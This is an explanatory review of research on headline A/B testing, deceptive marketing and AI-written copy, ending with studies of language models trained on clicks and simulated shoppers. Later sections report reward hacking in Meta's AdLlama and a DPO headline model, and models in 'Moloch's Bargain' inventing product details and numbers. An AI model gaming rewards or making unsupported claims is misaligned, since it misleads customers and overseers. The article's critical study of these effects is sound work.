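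All these features together predicted the better headline only 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss, and only 58% of the time for the pairs with the widest gaps in click-through rate. Fitting the model to nearly five times as many pairs did not improve its accuracy significantly, so Gligorić and colleagues concluded that the task is inherently hard. Their method only counts the words in headlines, and a model that took their meaning into account might do better.

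The two studies disagree about positive words, probably because of a difference in statistical precision. Gligorić and colleagues found no significant effect, but their estimate was in the same direction as the other study's, and they recorded only which headline won, not by how much.

It is harder to be sure that individual words caused the clicks, because Upworthy's writers rarely changed one word at a time. *Causal text* points out that texts in field experiments often differ in several words, which makes it difficult to credit any one of them. A writer who adds "awful" may also change the subject of the sentence and drop a name. Random assignment shows that one whole headline beat another, but any estimate of a single word's effect depends on the statistical model.

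Marketers nevertheless give confident advice about wording. *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) compared this advice and earlier research findings with Upworthy's results. The recommended features did affect clicks, but not always in the predicted direction.

Simpler headlines got more clicks at two very different publications, *The Washington Post* and Upworthy. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analysed 7,371 headline tests from the *Post* as well as the Upworthy archive, scoring each headline for simplicity with measures such as how common its words were and how easy it was to read. Differences in simplicity accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in CTR differences at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy. In a separate experiment, 524 members of the public were more likely to choose simply written headlines and later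 recognized phrases from them better. Professional writers who took the same test showed no such preference. A newsroom that relies on its own taste may therefore choose headlines that are harder to read than its audience would like, and in this case testing for clicks leads it to choose clearer ones.

### Do vague headlines win?

Upworthy was famous for curiosity gaps, headlines that withhold information to get readers to click. In an early success, it took a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" and renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", after which the video got 17 million views. If vaguer headlines always got more clicks, optimization would steadily push writers to tell readers less.

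The evidence comparing curiosity headlines with ordinary summaries was contradictory for years. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier results, of which two favoured curiosity, three favoured summaries, and four showed no detectable difference.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that researchers had gone wrong by sorting headlines into just two kinds, so they scored each headline from 0 to 5 for concreteness. Concreteness here means how easily a reader can picture what the headline describes. A headline's score is the average of its words' scores. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, while names of people, places and organizations automatically score 5. The scores matched human judgments fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61.

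In 8,977 Upworthy tests, a more concrete headline got more clicks when the other headlines in the same test were vague, but fewer when they were already very concrete. This fits a psychological theory that people are most curious when they know something about a subject but not everything. The boot shop might therefore gain by changing "Guess what just arrived" to "Six new waterproof boots just arrived", but lose by listing every style and price.

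One test reported by Robertson and colleagues shows how a concrete headline can win. A headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click-through rate of 0.92%. Another for the same story, which asked people who support the troops to sacrifice 12 minutes, had a rate of 0.21%. The winning headline was far more disturbing, but it also contained much more information about the story.

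Readers may also tire of a style. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines got far fewer clicks than its earlier ones, and the decline was much larger than the effect of any kind of word they studied. They suggest that clickbait worked best when it was new. Upworthy's audience and page layout also changed over those years, which may explain part of the decline.

### How much does picking the winner gain?

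Individual words change the click-through rate (CTR) by one or two percent, but whole headlines differ by much more. Chartbeat's *Optimize headlines, engage audiences with data-informed experimentation* reports that the winning headline's CTR is about 23% higher than the average headline's in a standard A/B test, and typically more than 50% higher in a test of five headlines. Chartbeat sells the software that runs such tests, so it has an interest in reporting large differences.

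Part of any winning headline's lead is luck. Suppose Upworthy tested five equally good headlines and showed each one the archive's average number of times. Each would get 54 clicks on average, but the luckiest of the five would typically get about 63, so it would look 16% better than average despite being no better. The more headlines a company tests, the luckier the winner is likely to be. Chartbeat's customers may run tests of a different size, so we can't simply subtract 16% from its figure, but the real gains are smaller than the measured ones unless Chartbeat corrects for luck.

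Even specialists can overlook chance when they compare headlines. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) uses two Upworthy headlines about the death penalty to show the power of framing. One got 19 clicks from 3,017 showings and the other got 26 from 2,974, a click-through rate 38% higher. But two equally good headlines would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the pair is a poor example of a real effect. Upworthy's archive of headline tests contains many differences too large for chance to explain.

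### What happens when writers are paid for clicks?

In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) checked summaries against their sources to find out whether the pursuit of clicks makes writing less accurate. In an experiment, she gave 149 freelance writers press releases and abstracts for published research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate, and they wrote 595 summaries, each with a headline and a short description.

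All the writers learned that the summaries were meant to inform the public, but Serra-Garcia randomly assigned them different incentives. She asked one group to be accurate, and offered a $5 bonus if a test reader could answer questions about the research. She asked a second group to make people want to read more, and offered the bonus if a reader chose to do so. The third group would get the bonus if a reader thought theirs was the summary people would share most often. The bonus was substantial, since the writers earned about $19 on average for the job.

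Coders who did not know each writer's incentive divided the summaries into separate statements and compared them with the source material. More than 3,700 other people then took part in experiments on how readers responded. In the last two columns of the table, the figures for statements and correct answers combine the first column with the estimated effect of each incentive.

| | Paid to inform | Paid for clicks | Paid for shares |
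|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statements per summary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Inaccurate statements per summary | 0.35 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Statements not in the source | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Summaries that mention the study's sample | 48% | 39% | 34% |
| Readers who click for more | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Correct answers from the summary alone | 57% | 52% | 50% |

Writers paid for clicks raised the click rate by a quarter without making more false statements about the research. They replaced some details of the research with their own material, often to make the subject feel relevant to the reader. They also wrote shorter, simpler summaries and used more exclamation marks.

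Accurate statements can still leave a false impression. UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* describes one of the studies the writers summarized, in which a compound in broccoli reduced the growth of cancer cells in mice. Leaving "in mice" out of a summary is deception by omission, like the boot shop's "20% off boots". No sentence in the summary is false, but readers may think the finding applies to them.

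Serra-Garcia found some evidence of such false impressions. Readers of the attention-seeking summaries were about three percentage points more likely to overestimate how closely a study's sample resembled the general US population. Those who read summaries written for clicks were also somewhat more likely to think that doctors officially recommended the behaviours in the studies, and to say that they would change their own behaviour, but the evidence for both effects was weak. Even among readers of the accurate summaries, between 50% and 72% wrongly believed that doctors officially recommended the diets and rocking beds in the studies.

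People who clicked got the full press release and learned much more, which made up for part of the loss. Averaged over everybody, the click incentive still lowered knowledge by about three percentage points when readers had the text in front of them. Whether a click-seeking summary leaves the public better informed therefore depends on how many people click, and in this experiment at least three-quarters did not.

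*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports two experiments, with 629 and 1,674 participants. People understood and remembered the news best when they read the full article with an accurate headline. Correct information in the article was probably not enough to undo the effect of a misleading clickbait headline.

Serra-Garcia's writers may have been more careful than most because they knew they were taking part in research. She therefore compared their headlines with news stories, blogs and tweets about the same studies, which rarely contradicted the research either. A more important limitation is that the writers had to guess what would attract readers. They did not see which drafts won and then write more like them, as people do when a company tests copy every week. The experiment measures the effect of wanting clicks, and repeated selection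 could have a larger effect.

Serra-Garcia also gave the task to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. It too included less detail when she asked it to attract attention, although the changes were smaller and it stayed closer to the source.

### How common are deceptive tactics in practice?

News headlines are a mild case, because publishers want readers to come back and readers can check a headline by clicking through to the article. Political fundraisers and online shops have more to gain from a single response. Two studies led by Arunesh Mathur, then a computer scientist at Princeton, measured how often these fundraisers and shops use deceptive tactics.

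The first, *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), examined about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping sites. An automated browser put products in the basket and went to the checkout. Software grouped similar text from the pages, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found at least one on about 11% of the sites. The most common was a message that stock was running low, which may be true.

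The researchers checked for false urgency by watching what happened when countdown timers ran out. Of the 361 sites with timers, 140 had at least one that started again or expired without ending the offer. Overall, 183 sites, fewer than 2% of those studied, used clearly deceptive practices. This is probably an underestimate, since the method could only find patterns in text, and outsiders often can't check whether a claim about stock is true.

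The second study is the analysis of US political emails mentioned earlier. Three of the tactics it examined were dark patterns, which were deceptive ways of presenting an email, such as making a first message look like part of an ongoing conversation. The other three, which the researchers detected with automated classification, were kinds of pressure or clickbait in the subject lines, including sensational language and withheld information. The typical active sender used the dark patterns in 5% of its emails and the subject-line tactics in 37%. By signing up from different parts of the country, the researchers could see that senders were testing different versions of the same email.

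Neither study had data on how people responded, so these rates show what senders did, not what worked. A campaign that tests its emails and keeps using a fake "Re:" may have found that it increases opens, or it may be copying other campaigns. Retailers also use false deadlines in emails, and customers have sued some of them over "last day" subject lines.

### How much of the gain requires deception?

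The features that won clicks in the Upworthy archive do not require deception. An honest writer can use a simple word, a sad word or "I", and can give enough detail to interest readers without telling the whole story. But each of these adds only a little, and together they explain very little of the difference in clicks between headlines. The rest comes from something the studies did not measure, which could include deception.

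The best estimate of what writers can gain without making more false statements is the 25% increase in clicks in Serra-Garcia's experiment. Some of that gain may have come from the missing details, since summaries with more accurate information tended to get fewer clicks. Some may also have come from the livelier style, which an honest writer could adopt while keeping "in mice". The experiment can't separate the two effects because it varied the writers' incentives rather than individual features of the text.

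Researchers could use the Upworthy data to test how much of the gain comes from deception. They could show people a headline, ask what they expect the article to say, and then have them compare their expectations with the article. If headlines that created false expectations won no more often than accurate ones, deception would explain little of the gain. The archive includes the opening lines of many articles, and Sudhir has collected the full text of articles behind the headlines for a project to train language models on the results.

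## How well does AI-written copy perform, and does anyone check that it is true?

In randomized trials, AI-written marketing copy has mostly performed about as well as human copy or somewhat better, and it costs much less to produce. The trials provide far less evidence about whether the copy is true. Researchers usually counted clicks and sales, and companies that checked claims before sending them rarely published the results. The two most useful exceptions are an online retailer's tracking of product returns and a review of 150,000 ads at Amazon.

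### Could AI replace three wine writers?

Wine Access, an online retailer, emails about 27,500 subscribers twice a day. Each newsletter promotes one wine in 200 to 600 words, and one of the company's three salaried writers takes roughly three hours to write it. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran three two-week trials there between January 2024 and March 2025. They randomly assigned subscribers to newsletters written by the staff writers, by AI, or by AI with a person editing the draft, with 8,000 to 9,000 people in each group. In the first trial, another 500 people received no newsletter.

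In *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI*, Dubé (2025) says ChatGPT was "terrible" at this task in December 2023. It produced clichés, poor grammar and hallucinations (false statements made up by the model). So for the first two trials, the researchers trained their own model on five years of the company's high-revenue newsletters and extra examples generated by GPT-4. For the third, they used Anthropic's Claude with a simple prompt and no special training.

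The table shows how much more or less profit the company could expect in a year than if it kept using its writers. Dubé projected these figures from the two-week results.

| Trial | AI alone, before writing costs | Edited AI, before writing costs | AI alone, after writing costs | Edited AI, after writing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, trained model | −$196,000 | −$393,000 | +$178,000 | −$144,000 |
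| Autumn 2024, trained model | −$254,000 | +$46,000 | +$120,000 | +$295,000 |
| Early 2025, Claude | +$278,000 | +$315,000 | +$652,000 | +$564,000 |

Before writing costs are counted, most of the differences are small enough to be chance. The $196,000 shortfall in the first trial amounts to 28 cents per subscriber every two weeks. These results don't prove that the AI and the writers sold wine equally well, but the company only needs to know whether the writers earn back their pay of $125,000 a year each. Dubé and Xu calculated that the writers' newsletters would have to bring in 53 cents more per subscriber every two weeks than the AI's to justify the cost.

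Claude did better than the trained model. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* reports a statistically significant gain on the wines featured in the newsletters, with projected annual profits of about $5.5 million for Claude and $5 million for the writers. Dubé had expected the edited drafts to do best in the first trial, but they came last.

All of these results are for copy that somebody had checked. Dubé and Xu promised every group a human fact-checker, independent of the writing team, in their plans for all three trials: *LLMs and e-mail marketing* (2023), *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study* (2024) and *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (2025). Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* also describes the AI newsletters as "reviewed by a writer". The trials therefore show that AI copy can sell wine after a person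 has corrected it, but not how many corrections it needed or whether the uncorrected drafts would have sold more.

In Dubé's projections, the only cost of the AI newsletters is a software licence of $1,000 a year or less. If AI drafts take longer to check than human ones, the company would save less than the table shows.

In one pair of newsletters, Claude's opening was easier to check than the human writers' praise. Claude began, "When a 99-point wine appears at $40, you pay attention", and a checker can look up that score and price in a minute. The writers called another wine "one of the must-have red wines of the West Coast", which is puffery, vague praise that nobody can prove false. Claude's line is more informative than the puffery if its numbers are right, but more misleading if they are wrong.

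Customers sent no complaints or inquiries about the newsletters. The researchers took this as a sign that the AI had copied the company's voice. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a reader who believes a false tasting note has no reason to complain within two weeks.

### Why did early AI subject lines fail at Nextdoor?

An early test at Nextdoor, the social network for neighbourhoods, shows how much worse plain AI copy did in 2023. Nextdoor emails users their neighbours' posts and had always used the first few words of each post as the subject line. Zeng and colleagues compared these subject lines with ones ChatGPT wrote.

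For one post, the rule produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", and ChatGPT produced "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" ChatGPT's line was more informative but got only 56% as many clicks. Zeng and colleagues thought it looked like marketing. The rule's line also had an advantage because it happened to break off just before revealing what the petition was for.

The 56% figure describes a single post, but ChatGPT also did worse overall. When it wrote subject lines from scratch, users' sessions on Nextdoor fell by 6.5% compared with the old rule. When Zeng and colleagues told it to extract the most interesting part of the post without editing it, sessions fell by 2.8%. They then added a reward model and used ChatGPT's line only when the reward model scored it higher than the post's opening words. With this system, sessions rose by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4%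 and advertising revenue by 1%.

A model that only copies a neighbour's words has little opportunity to add a false detail, but it can still choose a sensational line. One post opened with "Good morning neighbors", but ChatGPT picked a later line, "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car", which got more clicks. A model can also mislead by copying a true sentence and leaving out the one that qualifies it.

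Zeng and colleagues describe the reward model as a second safeguard against misleading, clickbait-like subject lines. But it was trained only on which of two lines got more clicks, in about 50,000 comparisons, so it can reject misleading lines only if they tend to get fewer clicks. It also identified the line with more clicks only 67% of the time.

Picking the best of five drafts raised the reward model's average score by 42% over a single draft, but Nextdoor measured no further gain in user engagement in a live test. Technical problems made that test noisy, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

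### What did Meta gain by training on clicks?

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama, Meta's model for rewriting advertisers' text, using a reward model built from about seven million pairs of human-written ads. The ads in each pair had the same picture and targeting and differed only in their main text, and Facebook had shown each ad at least 2,000 times. The reward model picked the ad with the higher click-through rate (CTR) in about 57% of the pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% for random guessing. This small advantage can still add up when training applies it to a very large number of drafts.

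The training procedure then made high-scoring text more likely, with deductions for length and for drift from the original model's writing. Suppose the boot shop's ad has three possible versions. Drift reflects how much more likely the trained model is to write the text than the original model was, and length is counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The penalties are 0.05 per unit of drift and 0.005 per token, and all the numbers are invented.

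| Version | Predicted reward | Drift | Length | Total after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 2.0 | 3 | 40 | 2.0 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 1.65 |
| Long and gushing | 2.3 | 8 | 90 | 2.3 − 0.40 − 0.45 = 1.45 |
| Short, with a false "last day" | 2.2 | 3 | 30 | 2.2 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 1.90 |

The penalties stop the gushing version from winning, although it has the highest predicted reward. But they do nothing to stop the false deadline, because "last day" is short and the original model already used such phrases.

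Even with the penalties, the ads eventually became irrelevant or repetitive while the predicted reward kept rising. Jiang and colleagues recognized this as reward hacking. They used a small number of human judgments and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version of the model from before the damage became serious. People can easily see that an ad repeats itself, and other symptoms can be just as visible. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that fine-tuning on headline tests raised the share of headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. But people would struggle to notice a plausible false claim about a product they don't know.

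Meta's trial covered 34,849 US advertisers and ran for ten weeks in early 2024. Compared with the model that only imitated good ads, AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%.

Better wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 versions of their ads on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group. This gave Meta's delivery system, which favours the versions that perform best, more ads to select from.

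Jiang and colleagues did not report how many ads contained false claims, whether users complained, or whether the extra clicks led to purchases. The limitations they list cover creativity, following advertisers' instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness. In the appendix, they mention hallucinations only in connection with the earlier imitation models. Some of those models' training examples came from a larger language model and contained more hallucinations than the human-written ones.

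The main safeguard in the trial was that advertisers had to select each version and could edit it first. They know their products better than an outside checker could. But they also want clicks, and a busy advertiser may carelessly approve a false deadline, as the marketing manager at the boot shop did.

Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra applied a similar idea to email in 2024, training a language model on the results of A/B tests. According to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), the model's subject lines got a higher click-through rate than human-written ones. As with AdLlama, click-through rate doesn't measure whether the winning lines described the emails more accurately.

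### Do the extra clicks lead to sales?

At Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where people sell to one another, AI-written email subject lines greatly increased clicks inside the email but did not increase purchases. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes the week-long test on more than a million users who had recently stopped visiting. The usual subject line named one recommended item and added that it and other items were on sale. The AI version described a theme that connected several of the recommendations.

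The open rate rose by only 0.46%, which could be chance, and the share of users who bought something did not change. Yet people tapped on items inside the email 24% more often, even though the same system had chosen the items. Jobson and colleagues suggest that the AI-written lines gave users a clearer idea of what was inside, which would make them the opposite of clickbait, but they have not tested this explanation.

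*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) describes three randomized trials at a video game company, with more than a million users in total. At best, emails revised by AI raised open rates by 22% and click rates by 20%. The effects on long-term retention were mixed, so the early gains are a poor guide to whether the emails helped the company over time.

Some vendors promise much more. Thompson, in *How to Use AI for A/B Testing Email Subject Lines*, claims that AI subject lines can raise open rates by 41%. Saufter's *The Ultimate Guide to Generative AI for Email Marketing* gives the same 41% as an increase in click-through rates and credits unnamed "studies". The shared number suggests somebody confused the two measures. Without a named study, readers can't find out which tool was tested, on whom, or against what, so neither claim adds to the evidence from trials.

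The strongest evidence on sales comes from a large international shopping platform, which tested seven uses of AI in 2023 and 2024. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, report the results. Three of the seven involved marketing copy:

- **Product descriptions.** Nearly 4.8 million shoppers saw either the original product page or the same page with an AI description added. The AI text raised sales by 2.1%.
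- **Push messages.** These are short notifications on customers' phones. Among 13.7 million customers, the group that included AI messages was 3.0% more likely to buy something. Sales rose by 1.6%, which could be chance.
- **Google ad titles.** AI rewrote the titles of ads for a random selection of products. Sales fell by 4.5%, which could also be chance, and the ads got fewer views and clicks. The researchers blame a model that nobody had adapted to advertising.

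AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 6.1% where the original description was missing or shorter than 50 words, but did not raise them significantly where it was longer. This is good evidence that AI copy can sell more by informing people, at least when the page would otherwise be almost empty.

The newest model in these marketing trials is the version of Claude that Wine Access used in early 2025, and today's models write considerably better. *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) reports a more recent randomized trial with 121 employees, but the trial concerned workplace emails, so its results are harder to apply to marketing.

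### Who checked whether the copy was true?

Amazon provides the most direct evidence on accuracy. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) describe a system that writes search ads for the company and report the results of a human review. The table compares this review with the checks in the other trials.

| Trial | Check on the claims | Complaints, ratings or unsubscribes | Returns or retention |
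|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Access (Dubé and Xu) | Fact-checker planned for every group, corrections not reported | No complaints | Not a planned outcome |
| Nextdoor (Zeng and colleagues) | AI told to copy users' words, errors not counted | Not reported | Weekly active users up 0.4% |
| Facebook (Jiang and colleagues) | Advertisers approved the text, errors not counted | Not reported | Not reported |
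| Mercari (Jobson and colleagues) | Staff reviewed samples, error rate not reported | Unsubscribes tracked, result not reported | Not reported |
| Game company (*Generative AI in Email Marketing*) | None mentioned in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract | Mixed retention |
| Shopping platform (Fang and colleagues) | No direct check reported | Ratings did not get worse | Returns fell for descriptions and push messages |
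| Amazon (Liu and colleagues) | Reviewers read 150,000 ads | None mentioned in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract |

Mercari's review was thorough, but it mostly addressed problems other than false claims. Before the trial, staff read samples of 1,000 subject lines in three rounds and found repetition, unnatural Japanese and awkward combinations of items. Lawyers checked the model's instructions for the risk of misinformation, and a filter removed items whose names contained rude or sensitive words. Each email carried a notice that AI had written its subject line. These steps probably prevented some false claims, but Jobson and colleagues don't report how many remained.

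Fang and colleagues checked return rates to find out whether AI copy had misled people into buying, since misled customers should send more products back. The return rate fell by 3.9% with AI product descriptions and by 11.4% with push messages, and customer ratings did not get worse. This counts against the idea that AI raised sales mainly by deceiving people about the products.

The result for push messages is surprisingly large. Only about 40% of the customers in the AI group received AI messages. If those customers account for the whole change, their return rate must have been more than a quarter lower, which is a lot to expect from a short notification. The comparison also covers only buyers, and because the messages affected who bought, the buyers in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Two of the five researchers consulted for the platform during the project and a third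 works there, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Return rates also don't reflect some kinds of deception. A customer who hurries because of a false deadline may like the boots and keep them. Other misled customers may not bother to return something cheap, and the average buyer in these two experiments spent only about $12 to $16. Return rates are most useful for detecting false claims that customers discover when they open the package.

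Amazon's reviewers looked at the ads themselves. Amazon's ad-writing system gives a language model information about relevant products before the model writes an ad, so it has to guess less. An earlier version without this information responded to the search term "Stanley Cup" with ads about ice hockey, when the shoppers wanted a popular brand of water bottle. In live tests, the new ads got up to 9% more clicks per showing than Amazon's standard templates.

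The reviewers rejected 2.79% of the 150,000 ads. Almost half of the rejected ads were irrelevant to the search, and 13.92% of them claimed too much. That makes about 580 overclaiming ads, or one in every 260 reviewed. This low rate is encouraging, but Amazon's system wrote 15 pieces of text for each search term, so about 6% of search terms would have at least one overclaim if the overclaims were spread at random.

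The true rate of faulty ads is probably higher, because the reviewers missed many. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample and found that 3% of the accepted ads should have failed and 29% of the rejected ads should have passed. If those rates apply to the whole set, the reviewers correctly stopped about 3,000 faulty ads and let about 4,400 through. Most of these faults may not have been about truth, since the reviewers also judged relevance and style.

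Human review is expensive, so Liu and colleagues built an automated checker that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment. It agreed with the human reviewers 89.57% of the time. Agreement with reviewers is a limited standard if they miss more than half of the faulty ads, because the checker would be counted as wrong whenever it caught an ad they had missed.

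## What do language models learn when they are trained on clicks or sales?

Language models that learn from clicks readily pick up a sensational style. There is weaker evidence that training on clicks or sales also teaches them to make false claims. In the best-known experiment on sales, the reported rise in misleading copy was about three extra pitches in a thousand, which could easily be due to chance.

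### How did "shocking" reach 44% of headlines?

The clearest evidence on style comes from three marketing researchers who trained a model on Upworthy's headline tests. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) describes their approach, and *From What Works to Why It Works* gives results for 23,437 tested headlines. Standard training on the test results raised the share of headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary. Sudhir reports in his slides on the project that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common, while rarer words almost disappeared.

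The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs only pairs of texts in which one beat the other, such as two headlines from the same A/B test. Unlike the training behind AdLlama, Meta's ad-writing model, it needs no separate reward model. It gives each headline a score

s = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

and converts two headlines' scores into the odds that one beats the other in the same way as a reward model.

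Training then adjusts the model until the headlines that won their tests tend to score higher than the ones that lost. A headline's score rises only if the model becomes more likely to write it, so the model learns which headlines win and learns to write them in the same step.

The number β controls how far training moves the model. When β is small, a modest advantage in tests can lead to a very large change in what the model writes. Suppose one kind of headline beats another in 61% of tests. With β = 1, the model can match that result by making the winning kind 26% more likely and the losing kind 21% less likely. With β = 0.1, it has to make the winning kind ten times as likely and the losing kind a tenth as likely.

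This probably helps to explain the rise of "shocking". The word fits almost any story, so using it more often improves the model's fit to many pairs at once, while a well-chosen detail helps with only one article. The tests also can't show how readers would respond to a site where nearly half the headlines used the word. If readers tired of Upworthy's style, as its falling click rates may suggest, they would probably tire of this one too.

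### Does a sensational style mean false claims?

*From What Works to Why It Works* calls the result reward hacking, and the label fits, since nobody wants a model that overuses one adjective in its headlines. But the result is not evidence that the model learned to lie. "Shocking" expresses an opinion, like puffery, and a headline can include it without misstating any fact. The boot shop's sale, with 20% off six styles for two weeks, shows how an ad's writing style and truth can vary separately.

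| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "20% off six boot styles" | "Italian-made boots, 20% off" |
| Sensational | "Shocking price cut on six boot styles" | "Shocking price cut ends tonight" |

Counting the word "shocking" flags both lines in the bottom row, although one of them is roughly accurate. It misses the false claim about Italy, which is the one a customer is least likely to notice. A company could remove every sensational word from its copy and still mislead people.

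The paper's abstract lists improvements in clickbait, hyperbole and vocabulary, which are mainly matters of style, although sensational words can mislead by making minor news seem important. To find out whether training on people's choices produces false claims, researchers have to check the copy against facts about the product.

### What did models learn from simulated shoppers?

El and Zou (2025) ran such a check in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models. The two models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, the researchers used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another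 1,024 for evaluation.

All the customers in the training were simulated. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played 20 characters who read two pitches and had to buy one of the products. One of the sample characters is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and wants to get back to her aunt and uncle.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two pitches for a product, each with notes on its reasoning, and the characters vote. Training then makes the model more likely to write the winning pitch and its reasoning. It discards the losing pitch, whereas DPO directly makes the losing text less likely.

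The other method, called text feedback, also uses the characters' comments. Before choosing a pitch, each character writes down what they thought of both, and the model learns to predict these comments as well as to write the winning pitch. Unlike a vote, which applies to a whole pitch, a comment can identify the sentence that persuaded a character or put them off.

El and Zou instructed the models to write a pitch that encouraged people to buy "while staying true to the provided description". To find pitches that broke this rule, they gave each pitch and product description to GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. The question they asked it was based on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main US law against deceptive business practices.

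The paper's main example of misrepresentation is a sales pitch for a Garmin watch case. The untrained model's pitch did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it included "soft and flexible silicone". The case may have been silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim because the product description does not mention it.

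The researchers asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. That wording doesn't quite fit this example, because a pitch that invents a material is itself deceptive but doesn't recommend deception to anybody. GPT-4o may have understood what the researchers wanted, since its answers agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches. But 20 pitches are too few to measure its accuracy when it flags only about 2% of all pitches. Wrongly flagging just 1% of honest pitches would produce about ten false alarms in 1,024.

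El and Zou also tested the trained model's copy on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% share among the simulated shoppers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the strength of the evidence because it was calculated as if all 925 answers were independent, but each person answered many questions and each pair of pitches got about 19 answers. Still, the result indicates that copy trained on simulated shoppers can appeal to real ones.

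The participants saw only the pitches, so they could not tell when a detail was invented. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on other knowledge and penalize false claims, which might reduce the problem.

### Do the headline figures hold up?

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* states that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The full sales results don't support pairing these two figures.

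| Model and training method | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's share was 6.3 percentage points above an even split. This was not an increase in total sales, which could not change because every character had to buy something. The flagged share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0%, after text feedback, a different training method. Rejection fine-tuning raised the flagged share by only 5.7%.

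The abstract's claim about elections also combines results from different models and training methods. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback. The increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. But the three figures for social media all come from Qwen with text feedback.

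A rise from 2.28% to 2.60% means about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times. In two of the runs, it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training. The whole difference comes from the other run, in which it flagged 18 before and 28 after.

Repeating the judgment reduces the effect of GPT-4o's inconsistency, but it does not remove sampling error. The same model would write different pitches on another day or for other products, and the number of misleading ones would vary slightly. If we treat each pitch as an independent sample, two models equally likely to write misleading pitches would differ by at least this much nearly two-thirds of the time.

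El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The share of sales pitches that were flagged rose in all eight comparisons (two models, two training methods and two audiences), but some comparisons share the same untrained pitches, and most of the differences are tiny. On average, GPT-4o flagged 1.70% of pitches before training and 2.06% after. Even with all the results pooled, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

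The results also give little reason to think that deception won the extra sales. If each of Llama's three extra misleading pitches had won every vote instead of half, together they would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to Llama's share of the choices, which rose by 5.9 points. In the human check, a rate of 2.60% implies that only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches were misleading. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many false claims, people mostly preferred the trained model's copy for other reasons. Qwen had the largest relative rise in flagged pitches, 57%, and won almost no extra sales.

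The disinformation results are mixed. GPT-4o checked social media posts for numbers that were not in the source article, whether or not those numbers were true. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. After text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts with such numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is well beyond chance. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts won more likes.

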